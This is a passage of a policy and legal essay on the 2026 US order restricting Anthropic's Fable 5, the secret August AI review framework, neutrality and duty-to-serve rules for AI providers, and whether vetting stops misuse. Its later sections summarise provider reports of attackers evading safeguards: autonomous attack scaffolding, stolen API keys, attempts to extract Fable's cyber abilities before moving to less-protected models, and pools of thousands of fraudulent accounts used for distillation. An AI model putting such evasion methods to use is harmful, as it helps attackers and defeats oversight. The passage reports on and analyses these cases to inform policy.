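The fullest account of the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts it, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the weakness, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the weakness serious enough to speak of a "cyber weapon". An unnamed White House official, speaking to Politico, called the controls "a last resort" and said that officials had first spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. If this is accurate, the government faced a company that was judging the safety of its own product while selling it, and used compulsion only after persuasion failed. (It does seem to have given persuasion only a few hours.)

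Anthropic replied that the report contained nothing special and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. When it later tested the findings on other models, less capable ones matched what Fable 5 had done, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If rival models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable 5 mostly inconvenienced its customers.

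Critics also argued that the broader gap between Anthropic and its rivals was small. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The same week as the ban, Moonshot released a new coding model that anyone could download. The test results are weaker evidence than the replication, because ten attempts are too few to compare models reliably and Mythos Preview predates the two models in the order.

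In reply to its critics, the government could have made more of the possibility that a hole in Fable 5's filters would expose more than a similar hole in GPT-5.5's. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. Officials could reasonably worry about what else would get through, even if the reported results were ordinary.

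But testers can investigate that question. The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Anthropic says they examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The government hasn't published a finding to the contrary. The public evidence favors the critics, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

### Is using a model an export?

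American export rules cover technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country.

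Commerce's letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published on 16 June, used both tools. It required a licence for sending the models abroad and for releasing them to a foreign national anywhere. But Anthropic's customers receive only a model's answers, not the model itself, so the order could cover their access only if letting people use a model counts as releasing it to them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Someone who uses Fable 5 doesn't see its weights or source code.

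Commerce would most likely answer that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. The essay in *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

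The provisions that Commerce cited were also a poor fit. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to Canadians. Another allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In May 2025, the Trump administration had also scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have put some model weights on the control list.

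Rozenshtein was more charitable than most and called the legal framework plausible on its face. He considered the theory that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, because they contain information needed to build a tool that the export rules cover, such as software for cyber attacks. This theory avoids the problem of release, since users receive the answers, but it would justify controlling only those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which is the fact the two sides disputed.

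In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought the bill was necessary because export controls hadn't traditionally covered software used over the internet.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that neither the statute nor the regulations let Commerce treat use of a hosted model as a release. Commerce lifted the order a week later. Another government could therefore try the same legal theory, and whether it is lawful is no clearer than before.

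### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't disclose who had read the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

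The June order and press reports show the framework's outline. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an NSA-led group that would get access to a model for up to 30 days before release. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the order also gives the White House chief of staff a specific role in designating which models the framework covers. That makes it easier to suspect politics in a decision that is supposed to depend on technical tests. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and applies only to models a provider can still switch off.

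*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that large companies have seen it while most open-source developers haven't. A company that knows the test can prepare for it, so the secrecy favours companies that are already large. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government had redacted nearly everything of interest.

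In *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026). The article's full title calls the arrangement a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

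Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the government's steps add up to a licence requirement, though no single step created one. The government showed in June that it could remove a model from the market, and two weeks later OpenAI "voluntarily" held back GPT-5.6 until officials were satisfied. Companies now know what might happen if they decline to hold a model back. He imagines an administration approving early access for one political party and not the other before an election, without anyone finding out.

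However, the June order expressly creates no licence, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, even worried that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. Whether the August framework works like a licence depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and outsiders can't tell. GPT-5.6 is the clearest evidence for Conner's view, because OpenAI thought the model was ready for sale and still waited for permission.

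Calling this arrangement "licensing" may be too generous. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the conditions, expect a decision and challenge a refusal. OpenAI got a decision in under two weeks, but it had no published conditions to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

### What the process lacked

The chlorine shippers in the Union Pacific case were better off than Anthropic's customers, because they could follow published safety rules and then insist on service. No such rules existed for AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, but it still couldn't have known which findings would lead to an order or how serious they had to be.

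The Atlantic Council's article proposes that Commerce publish which capabilities trigger a review, what threshold separates a flaw to patch from an emergency, what notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict one only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. Congress would see that finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

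Most of this is sensible, but some of it would have changed little in June. The order lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened it. Advance notice would have helped customers most, but it is also the hardest protection to keep in a real emergency, because it would warn attackers too. The written finding looks more useful, because officials would have had to state what the weakness allowed that other models didn't, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests within days.

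The proposals also focus on the provider, so our firm would have received no notice of its own and had nothing to appeal. Any law creating a duty to serve would have to excuse a provider that the government had forbidden to serve someone. If an official letter is enough to trigger that exception, the government could end a customer's right to service by sending one. Lawmakers would need to specify what the government has to show first, and let affected customers as well as providers challenge the decision.

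### What nationality checks would have changed

If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, most Americans could have kept both models. But it would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from everyone, because it couldn't have identified foreign users without checking Americans too. A 2024 proposal to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers had the same drawback.

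Checking the account holder wouldn't have been enough, either. Our firm has one account for twelve people. If one of them were in the country on a work visa, the firm would have had to keep her away from the model, perhaps by moving her to other work. It is less clear whether the order would also have covered a foreign engineer who worked for a client and only read the firm's reports.

Nationality is a crude measure of risk. The check would have let in an American criminal and kept out a British hospital's security team. The government's list of 26 June worked better because it was based on which organisation someone belonged to, as vetted access is. But officials can't examine millions of customers by hand, as they can a few dozen organisations.

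If Anthropic had already had nationality checks in place, the ban might also have lasted longer. Because Anthropic had to shut everyone out, American businesses had the same reason as foreign ones to want the order lifted. A ban that shut out only foreigners would have met less resistance in Washington.

### What advocates of government control conclude

The events of June give some support to people who want the government to decide. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticised an earlier White House intervention over Mythos as improvised, but still holds that private companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter for national security. Anthropic partly agrees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two days before the order that the government should have the power to block a model when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. On Sacks's account,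 asking politely had failed, which supports giving the government a power with legal force. The order also produced results. Within three weeks, Anthropic had built a better filter and promised closer cooperation.

Those advocates mostly don't defend how the government did it. Amodei had also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but the June order came without published standards or an independent assessment. They conclude that Congress should create a proper power to restrict models, so that officials don't have to stretch export law when they are alarmed.

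A statute could supply the criteria, the notice and the appeal, but a government's refusal would still differ from a company's because it can cover more than one provider. When Anthropic turns our firm away, the firm can try OpenAI. Between 26 and 30 June, it could buy neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6, because the US government was holding back both.

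## Do AI providers hold the kind of power that has justified a duty to serve?

In the last days of June 2026, when the US government was holding back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, our twelve-person code-review firm could still have used other models. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, Anthropic was selling older Claude models, and anyone could download Moonshot's new coding model. The firm's reviews would have been somewhat worse, but it could have kept working.

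The case for a duty to serve depends a good deal on how much a refused customer would lose. Innkeepers had to take in travellers who needed a bed for the night, and the London dock company had to serve merchants who had nowhere else to go. If an AI customer can easily go elsewhere, a refusal does little harm, and a law against it might do more harm than good.

### How far do frontier models resemble a utility?

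According to Sitaraman, the businesses that the law regulated as networks and utilities tend to share certain features, though no checklist ever decided which ones qualified. They usually supply something that people need in order to do other things. They tend to sell services rather than goods, and competition among them is usually weak.

Software companies already depend on frontier models as an input. In the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, an American startup incubator, nine in ten companies had built their business around AI, and Ramzanali and Wheeler say that nearly all of them relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for their models. Other businesses depend on AI much less. According to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing.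 AI is far less widely used than electricity, which practically every business uses, but Congress regulated railways and telephones before everybody relied on them.

Selling a service gives a company more control over who gets it than selling a good does. If a shop won't sell you a hammer, you can buy one from somebody who already has one. A shipper refused by a railway had no such option, because nobody can store rail journeys and resell them. Access to a closed model is more like the journey. Our firm could ask a friend with an account to put its questions to Claude, but it would have to keep asking because every client brings new questions, and the provider's conditions also bind anyone who resells access. A customer can turn the service into something it keeps only by training another model on the answers, and the large providers forbid customers to build rivals that way.

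It is much less clear whether competition is weak. Sitaraman lists several things that can weaken it. One or a few firms may be able to supply everybody most cheaply. The service may become more valuable as more people join, as a telephone network does. Some customers may find it too expensive to switch. Firms may also have to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders. This last condition plainly doesn't apply, because Claude users don't need to reach ChatGPT users. Most of the argument about regulating AI providers concerns the other three.

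### Concentration and conflicts of interest

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that the AI industry is an oligopoly. A few companies design and make the chips, three run most of the cloud computing, and a small group develops the leading models. They expect this to lead to high prices, poor service and discrimination against customers, and think rules set in advance will work better than antitrust lawsuits afterwards. They also reject the common objection that AI moves too fast to regulate, arguing that the structure of the supply chain is fairly stable even though the models change every few months.

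For the models themselves, the usual evidence is a set of market shares from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Ramzanali and Rajan cite its December 2025 analysis of spending on API access, which gave Anthropic 40 per cent, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it might be tempted to exaggerate Anthropic's share, but this matters less because the worry about concentration rests on the combined 88 per cent of the three largest firms. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' shares. Here that gives 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834, and the 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

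The figures also count money, so they barely include open-weight models that companies run on their own computers. They are a year old, and OpenAI's share had fallen from half to about a quarter in the two years before that. Newer independent estimates of market share are hard to find. The closest is a March 2026 report in The Information, cited in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion while Anthropic narrowed the gap. That report covers the companies' whole revenue, not just API sales, and leaves out Google.

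A concentrated market is more troubling when the suppliers compete with their own customers. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which makes legal software using OpenAI's models among others, so OpenAI has a reason to favor Harvey over rival legal startups. Ramzanali and Rajan found no law that would stop it. They don't show that OpenAI has done so, but they cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had pushed a startup down the queue for scarce chips to supply a model developer it had partnered with.

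Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for around $3 billion when Anthropic cut its access to Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and a spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Neither explanation concerned misuse. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest another possible motive: Anthropic sells a competing tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, had called competition with API customers a "delicate question for all of the labs".

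A model developer can also gain influence by buying a tool that people use to access models. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, signalled that it would probably acquire Cursor, which lets users choose among many companies' models. Ramzanali and Wheeler expect that under common ownership Cursor and xAI would each have a reason to favour the other.

### What a neutrality rule would do

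Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a statute that would ban providers from treating similarly situated customers unequally, in wording modelled on section 202 of the Communications Act. The ban would cover price, speed, rate limits, uptime and the choice of model versions. It would count a provider's own products as customers, so Anthropic would need a good reason to give Claude Code faster service than it gives an independent tool.

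The draft would ban some practices outright. A provider couldn't bundle a model with a product that the model doesn't need, or charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once. It couldn't use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. It couldn't favor its own affiliates when computing power was short. Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and on denying service.

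The rule on shortages, which is much like the old rule for sharing out coal wagons, would have dealt with Anthropic's claim about capacity. Kaplan's explanation is harder to deal with. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off, and they are probably right, since competition is not among the exceptions. But the draft doesn't define "similarly situated", and Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was in a different situation from an independent one. The steamboat owners in *Jencks v. Coleman* made a similar argument for shutting out a rival line's agent.

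A provider could still refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary, companies on government sanctions or security-risk lists, and anyone the law forbids it to serve. The draft takes its definition of foreign control from the 2024 law against TikTok, under which a 20 per cent stake is enough. If a Chinese group owned the holding company with a 40 per cent stake in our firm, a provider could refuse the firm under the neutrality rule, although Anthropic's own limit of half would not exclude it.

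The security exception has a drafting mistake. It lists things the law does not "require" a provider to do, including protecting against malicious or illegal activity. Read literally, it excuses providers from guarding against attackers, but Ramzanali and Rajan's explanation makes clear that it was meant to let providers turn attackers away. A committee would presumably fix the wording. The definition of a provider would also need work because it has no minimum size, so a two-person startup offering a small model would have the same obligations as OpenAI.

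The best historical support for the rule comes from the telephone industry, as David Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describes in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*. Before its breakup in the 1980s, AT&T's Bell System controlled more than 85 per cent of local telephone service and 82 per cent of the equipment market. It protected its equipment business by forbidding customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines. The FCC's *Carterfone* decision of 1968 opened the network to devices that didn't harm it, and the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence credits the change with the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem. The local Bell companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from AT&T's subsidiary in 1982 and 58 per cent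 in 1986.

Lawrence concludes that large model developers could hold back the applications built on their models in the same way, for instance through restrictive licences. But a maker of answering machines in 1965 couldn't take its product to another telephone company, and no AI provider has a market share close to Bell's. Bell's case still shows that opening the market for products that depend on an entrenched supplier can bring a lot of innovation. The Princeton scholars Felix Chen and Mihir Kshirsagar find that societies gained most from earlier infrastructure booms when the assets outlasted the companies that built them and regulation stopped a few owners from taking the profits of everyone downstream (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Chen & Kshirsagar on Who Will Benefit from GenAI Infrastructure*, 2026).

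Some politicians want to go further and remove the conflict of interest. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published the outline of a National AI Charter Act, which she had not yet introduced as a bill. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and a new federal authority would license smaller ones. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and exclusive bundling deals would be illegal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Google, which designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains models, would presumably have to break itself up. A neutrality rule would be a smaller step, because it would regulate how Google treats customers without breaking it up, but the regulator would need to be able to detect slight delays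 in one customer's answers.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans large platforms from favouring their own products. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

### The case that competition is enough

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, think the alarm about market power is misplaced. They start from the economists' definition of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. AI seems to fit this definition because training a model is expensive, while answering one more question is cheap.

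Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. By their rough figures, training a leading model costs $1 billion and answering everybody's questions costs $5 billion, so one firm could serve the whole market for $6 billion. Two firms that split the customers would each have to pay for training, which brings the total to $7 billion. Strictly speaking that is still a natural monopoly, but competition adds only a sixth to the cost and gives customers a second supplier. These figures leave out research, on which the leading companies spend enormous amounts and which each has to do for itself. Once research is counted, the economics seem to favour a handful of firms at the frontier. The mobile telephone market ended up much the same way. Lawrence notes that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile each built an expensive national network and still compete.

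Goldstein and Salib put more weight on the companies just behind the leaders. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. On that trend, a model that cost $1 billion would cost an eighth as much two years later. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a model that is nearly as good can cost far less. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024, when OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on the weaker GPT-4. (DeepSeek's figure excludes research.)

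Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models about six months behind, but the lag is now shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly sold closed models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. It is also wider for customers who want an American model, since Raschka put Amazon's Ergo about six months behind.

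Prices have fallen quickly too. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 in 2025 and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching any given benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. The lead also keeps changing hands. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October 2026. By its November report, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places.

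One company's users might make its lead permanent, as Facebook's did, if their data improved its models. Lawrence thought in 2024 that popular models might improve faster because they learn from more conversations. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. They argue that this method depends on good practice problems and that users' conversations add little. But they admit that user data might matter again for skills a model has to learn in the real world, such as an electrician's.

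Even if a few companies gained market power, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about it for now. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt suggesting that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep trying but not so much that success is unprofitable. A regulator who set quality standards for models would have to guess which research was worth pursuing, and the best experts disagree about that.

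This is a good argument against regulating prices and quality like an electricity company's, but a much weaker one against neutrality. An obligation to serve Windsurf on the same terms as Claude Code leaves Anthropic free to set its prices and choose its research. It removes only the profit from favouring its own tools. Ramzanali and Rajan also reply that a market where the lead keeps changing is a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has power over its customers for a few months, and they fear that a startup could fail in that time.

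### Whom does competition protect?

For most chat app users, a model three months behind is good enough. A trade-law blog post, *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), predicts that the second- or third-best model will be more than enough for the average person, who will then choose mainly on trust and cost. Someone who wants help with a cover letter can switch providers in a couple of minutes.

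A company that sells a coding tool is in a different position because its customers can also switch in a couple of minutes. Some of Windsurf's users left when it lost Claude, even though other companies sold good models. Those users presumably wanted Claude in particular, so for them Anthropic had what Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly, an effective monopoly over some set of users. Even so, Windsurf survived. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire its leaders and license its technology, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. The evidence of serious, lasting harm from a cut-off is therefore weaker than the amount of discussion suggests.

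Switching to a downloadable model would be harder for our firm than the three-month gap suggests. It would need to rent computers or pay a hosting company, test its product again, and explain to clients why a Chinese model was reading their code, even if the model ran on American machines and sent nothing abroad. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma, in an op-ed described by Fordham Law News' *Prof. Chinmayi Sharma Argues Open-Weight AI Models Aren't the Solution*, says such models "aren't the panacea" their promoters claim. Solaiman observes that a closed model with a simple interface can reach far more people than an open one that needs equipment and skill. Still, a firm with engineers could switch in a few weeks, an option that farmers facing Chicago's grain elevators didn't have.

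Competition helps least when every provider has the same reason to refuse. OpenAI would have been glad to serve Windsurf after Anthropic cut it off, because a customer refused for competitive reasons is often attractive to a rival. But when European banks turned away asylum seekers, each bank had the same worry about documents and fines, so having thousands of banks to try didn't help much. AI customers who look risky, or who cost more to check than they pay, could easily end up in the same position. OpenAI and Anthropic already exclude customers in China, for broadly similar reasons.

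Neutrality rules and a duty to serve therefore deal with different problems. A neutrality rule mainly protects app makers from a supplier that is also a rival, and competition among suppliers already gives them some protection. A duty to serve matters most to people no provider much wants as customers. Like the European right to a bank account, it can be justified even if no company has market power.

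### Training a rival on the answers

The large providers' terms forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model. A blog essay argues for making AI providers common carriers, which would end such bans. It compares the bans to a telephone company claiming the right to stop its customers from building a competing service over its lines. It also argues that because companies trained these models on centuries of other people's writing, society should keep the right to build on the result.

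The telephone comparison is better than it may look. Bell's ban on other companies' devices, like the training ban, applied to every customer equally, but it wasn't neutral because it protected Bell's own business from rivals. Similarly, a railway couldn't have refused to carry rails just because a competitor meant to lay them.

But a provider makes the answers it delivers, unlike a carrier shipping someone else's rails. Lawrence similarly distinguishes a telephone line, which passes on what someone else said, from a model, which generates the content itself. A customer who trains a rival on millions of answers copies much of what the provider spent its research money on. Providers say the ban on this protects that investment. They also say it protects their safeguards, because a copy can gain the original's abilities without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some people have used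 fake accounts to copy models on a large scale, which suggests that they find the copies valuable.

The investment argument is in tension with the case against regulation. Goldstein and Salib say that competition from fast followers limits the leaders' power. If some of those followers catch up by training on the leaders' answers, a fully effective ban on that practice would slow them down and leave the leaders with more power over their customers. Providers can reasonably want protection from copying, but they can't also take full credit for the competition that copying supports. Nobody knows how much followers rely on copying to catch up, since they also benefit from published research and cheaper training.

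The safeguards argument is strongest for vetted access. If a customer trained a new model on the answers of a model that writes working attacks, the new model would give restricted skills to people who never passed a check, so a provider has good reason to forbid that training however much the customer pays. The argument is weakest for small, ordinary uses. Our firm might want to train a small model on its past reports to sort flaws by urgency without paying for a frontier model each time. That would hardly threaten Anthropic, but the firm might hesitate because Anthropic also sells security tools and could call it a competitor. A law could let customers train models for their own use and still allow providers to ban copies intended for sale as rivals.

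### Is access to AI a right?

The argument so far has mostly concerned businesses, but much of the talk about rights concerns individuals. In *Access to Generative AI*, Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) say that many technologies have started as a privilege for people who can afford them, and that access became a right once people couldn't take a meaningful part in society without it. They ask whether generative AI is on the same path.

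Usage figures suggest that it hasn't got there. Gallup (November 2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 per cent used it daily. Nearly half therefore used it more rarely or never, and they had jobs. A bank account is more necessary than that, because employers pay wages into one and landlords expect transfers out of it. Nobody needs a ChatGPT account to be paid. (It had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but popularity is not the same as necessity.)

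Some people may need AI even if people on average do not. A junior programmer without it may already struggle to find work. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that even people who aren't required to use AI can lose out when their opponents use it. His example in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026) is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo. Her landlord's lawyer drafts an eviction notice with AI and her insurer uses AI to deny her claim, while she has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Frazier cites a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers on complex legal questions 75 per cent of the time. That makes it plausible that a good model would help Maria, though good answers to legal questions may not be enough to win an eviction case.

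Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, calls in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025) for "treating access to AI as a right" so that AI doesn't repeat the inequalities that railways, electricity and the internet left behind. He may well mean it, but OpenAI would also gain a lot of customers. A right ordinarily gives its holder a claim against somebody, but applicants whom OpenAI turns down for its cybersecurity programme have no outside body to appeal to. If Lehane's right is only a goal for public policy, it would require very little of OpenAI.

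The strongest case at present is for a right not to lose access arbitrarily. Such a right wouldn't depend on everybody needing AI. Someone who has organised her work or studies around a model can suffer when a provider closes her account without a reason, even if most of her neighbours have never used one. Giving her a reason and a chance to correct a mistake would be a small burden on the provider.

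### Why a duty to serve doesn't make AI cheap

A right of this kind would not get Maria more than her five exchanges, because she can't afford more and no provider has refused her. Common carriers could charge enough to earn a return. Even after US Magnesium won its rate case, Union Pacific could charge the company about three and a half times the variable cost.

The journalist James O'Malley has a milder version of Maria's problem. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), he writes that he kept running out of tokens and, when asked what he wanted for Christmas, wondered whether ChatGPT sold gift cards. He describes himself as middle-class, and a duty to serve would give him nothing, because OpenAI is already willing to sell to him.

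In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, warns that falling prices won't close the gap by themselves. The price of a given task has fallen sharply, but people with money move on to longer tasks and newer models. If a tenant's free chatbot becomes as good as last year's paid one, the landlord's lawyer may have a team of AI agents by then.

If poorer customers are to get cheap service, someone else has to pay for it. Telephone regulators once kept household bills low partly by letting Bell charge more to businesses and long-distance callers, who had nowhere else to go. An AI provider that raised its business prices to subsidise poorer customers like Maria would lose business to a rival, or to a hosting company with a three-month-old open model. The competition that weakens the case for utility regulation also makes such a subsidy hard to sustain,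 so the money would have to come from taxes or from a charge on every large provider.

Frazier proposes such an arrangement, in which Congress would set up an AI Access Fund and the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers. Every American would get a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of large providers or from the Universal Service Fund, which telephone companies pay into and which subsidises phone and internet service. Frazier prefers this to Sam Altman's idea of giving everyone a share of OpenAI's computing power, because it wouldn't tie people to one company.

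He doesn't say how large the allowance should be. Ten dollars a month for about 260 million American adults would cost roughly $31 billion a year, and the Universal Service Fund has been spending about $8 billion a year. A smaller allowance for people on low incomes would be easier to pay for, and would reach Maria if her income was low enough, but it would leave out Americans in O'Malley's position.

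The allowance wouldn't guarantee Maria an account, either. Frazier writes that she would choose her model "the way she chooses her bank", but banks turn people away, and some of those people can't find out why. If her identity document didn't match a provider's records, she could be unable to spend her monthly allowance. Congress could prevent this by certifying only providers that agreed to accept anyone who met published conditions.

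## Does vetting stop misuse, and whom does it shut out by mistake?

A provider that had to accept everyone who met published conditions would want conditions that honest people can meet and attackers can't. No conditions do this perfectly, because criminals can have passports and some honest people have no identity documents. Vetting is therefore worth doing only if it hinders misuse more than it burdens everyone else.

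Attackers have to spend time and money to get past vetting, and they risk being identified. Vetting also burdens honest applicants with paperwork, delay and lost privacy, and providers still refuse some of them. Both effects are hard to measure because providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they report much less about the honest people they turn away.

### What providers have caught

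Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of them had used Claude to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 had used it for the harder task of moving through a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The company devised the rating itself and studied only the cases it knew most about, so part of the rise may reflect better detection.

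The dangerous accounts stood out very little. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, and the risk was the same whether they worked through the chat app, the API or a coding tool. The most dangerous accounts differed mainly in the software they had built around the model, which let it go from one stage of an attack to the next with little human help. A provider can see that only once the customer has started work, so an admission check would miss it however many documents it required.

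A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, they stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a genuine business, which would presumably have passed any identity check.

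All the attackers in that report used models on general sale. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and no attempt to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. That is encouraging, but Fable had been available for only about two months by the end of August, and Mythos had few customers. An attacker who fooled the vetters would also be among the hardest to detect afterwards. Fable is open to any paying customer, so its clean record is better evidence for its filters than for vetting.

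In one case, according to Anthropic, staff at Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those had weaker protection. The safeguards made misuse harder, but partly by diverting it to other models.

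### Five thousand accounts at a time

Most of the fraud in the September report was aimed at copying Claude through distillation. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The traffic came mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts, one with nearly 5,000 accounts. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic moved to the other. Moonshot allegedly used a network of 5,380 accounts. These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and it has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models. But even if the totals are somewhat too high, thousands of fraudulent accounts got past the checks on ordinary accounts.

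If Anthropic had caught 90 per cent of a 5,000-account pool at sign-up, 500 accounts would have remained. A copying campaign would then have had to send ten times as much traffic through each remaining account, making them easier to spot. But the check would not have stopped someone who needed only one account.

Some misuse needs high volume but no dangerous capability. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The apps showed each user roughly three invented people for every real one. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so neither a filter on dangerous topics nor a restricted tier would have stopped the scheme. A rule like the American one for bulk callers would at least have required someone to ask the operator about the nature of its business.

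### How long can a restriction hold?

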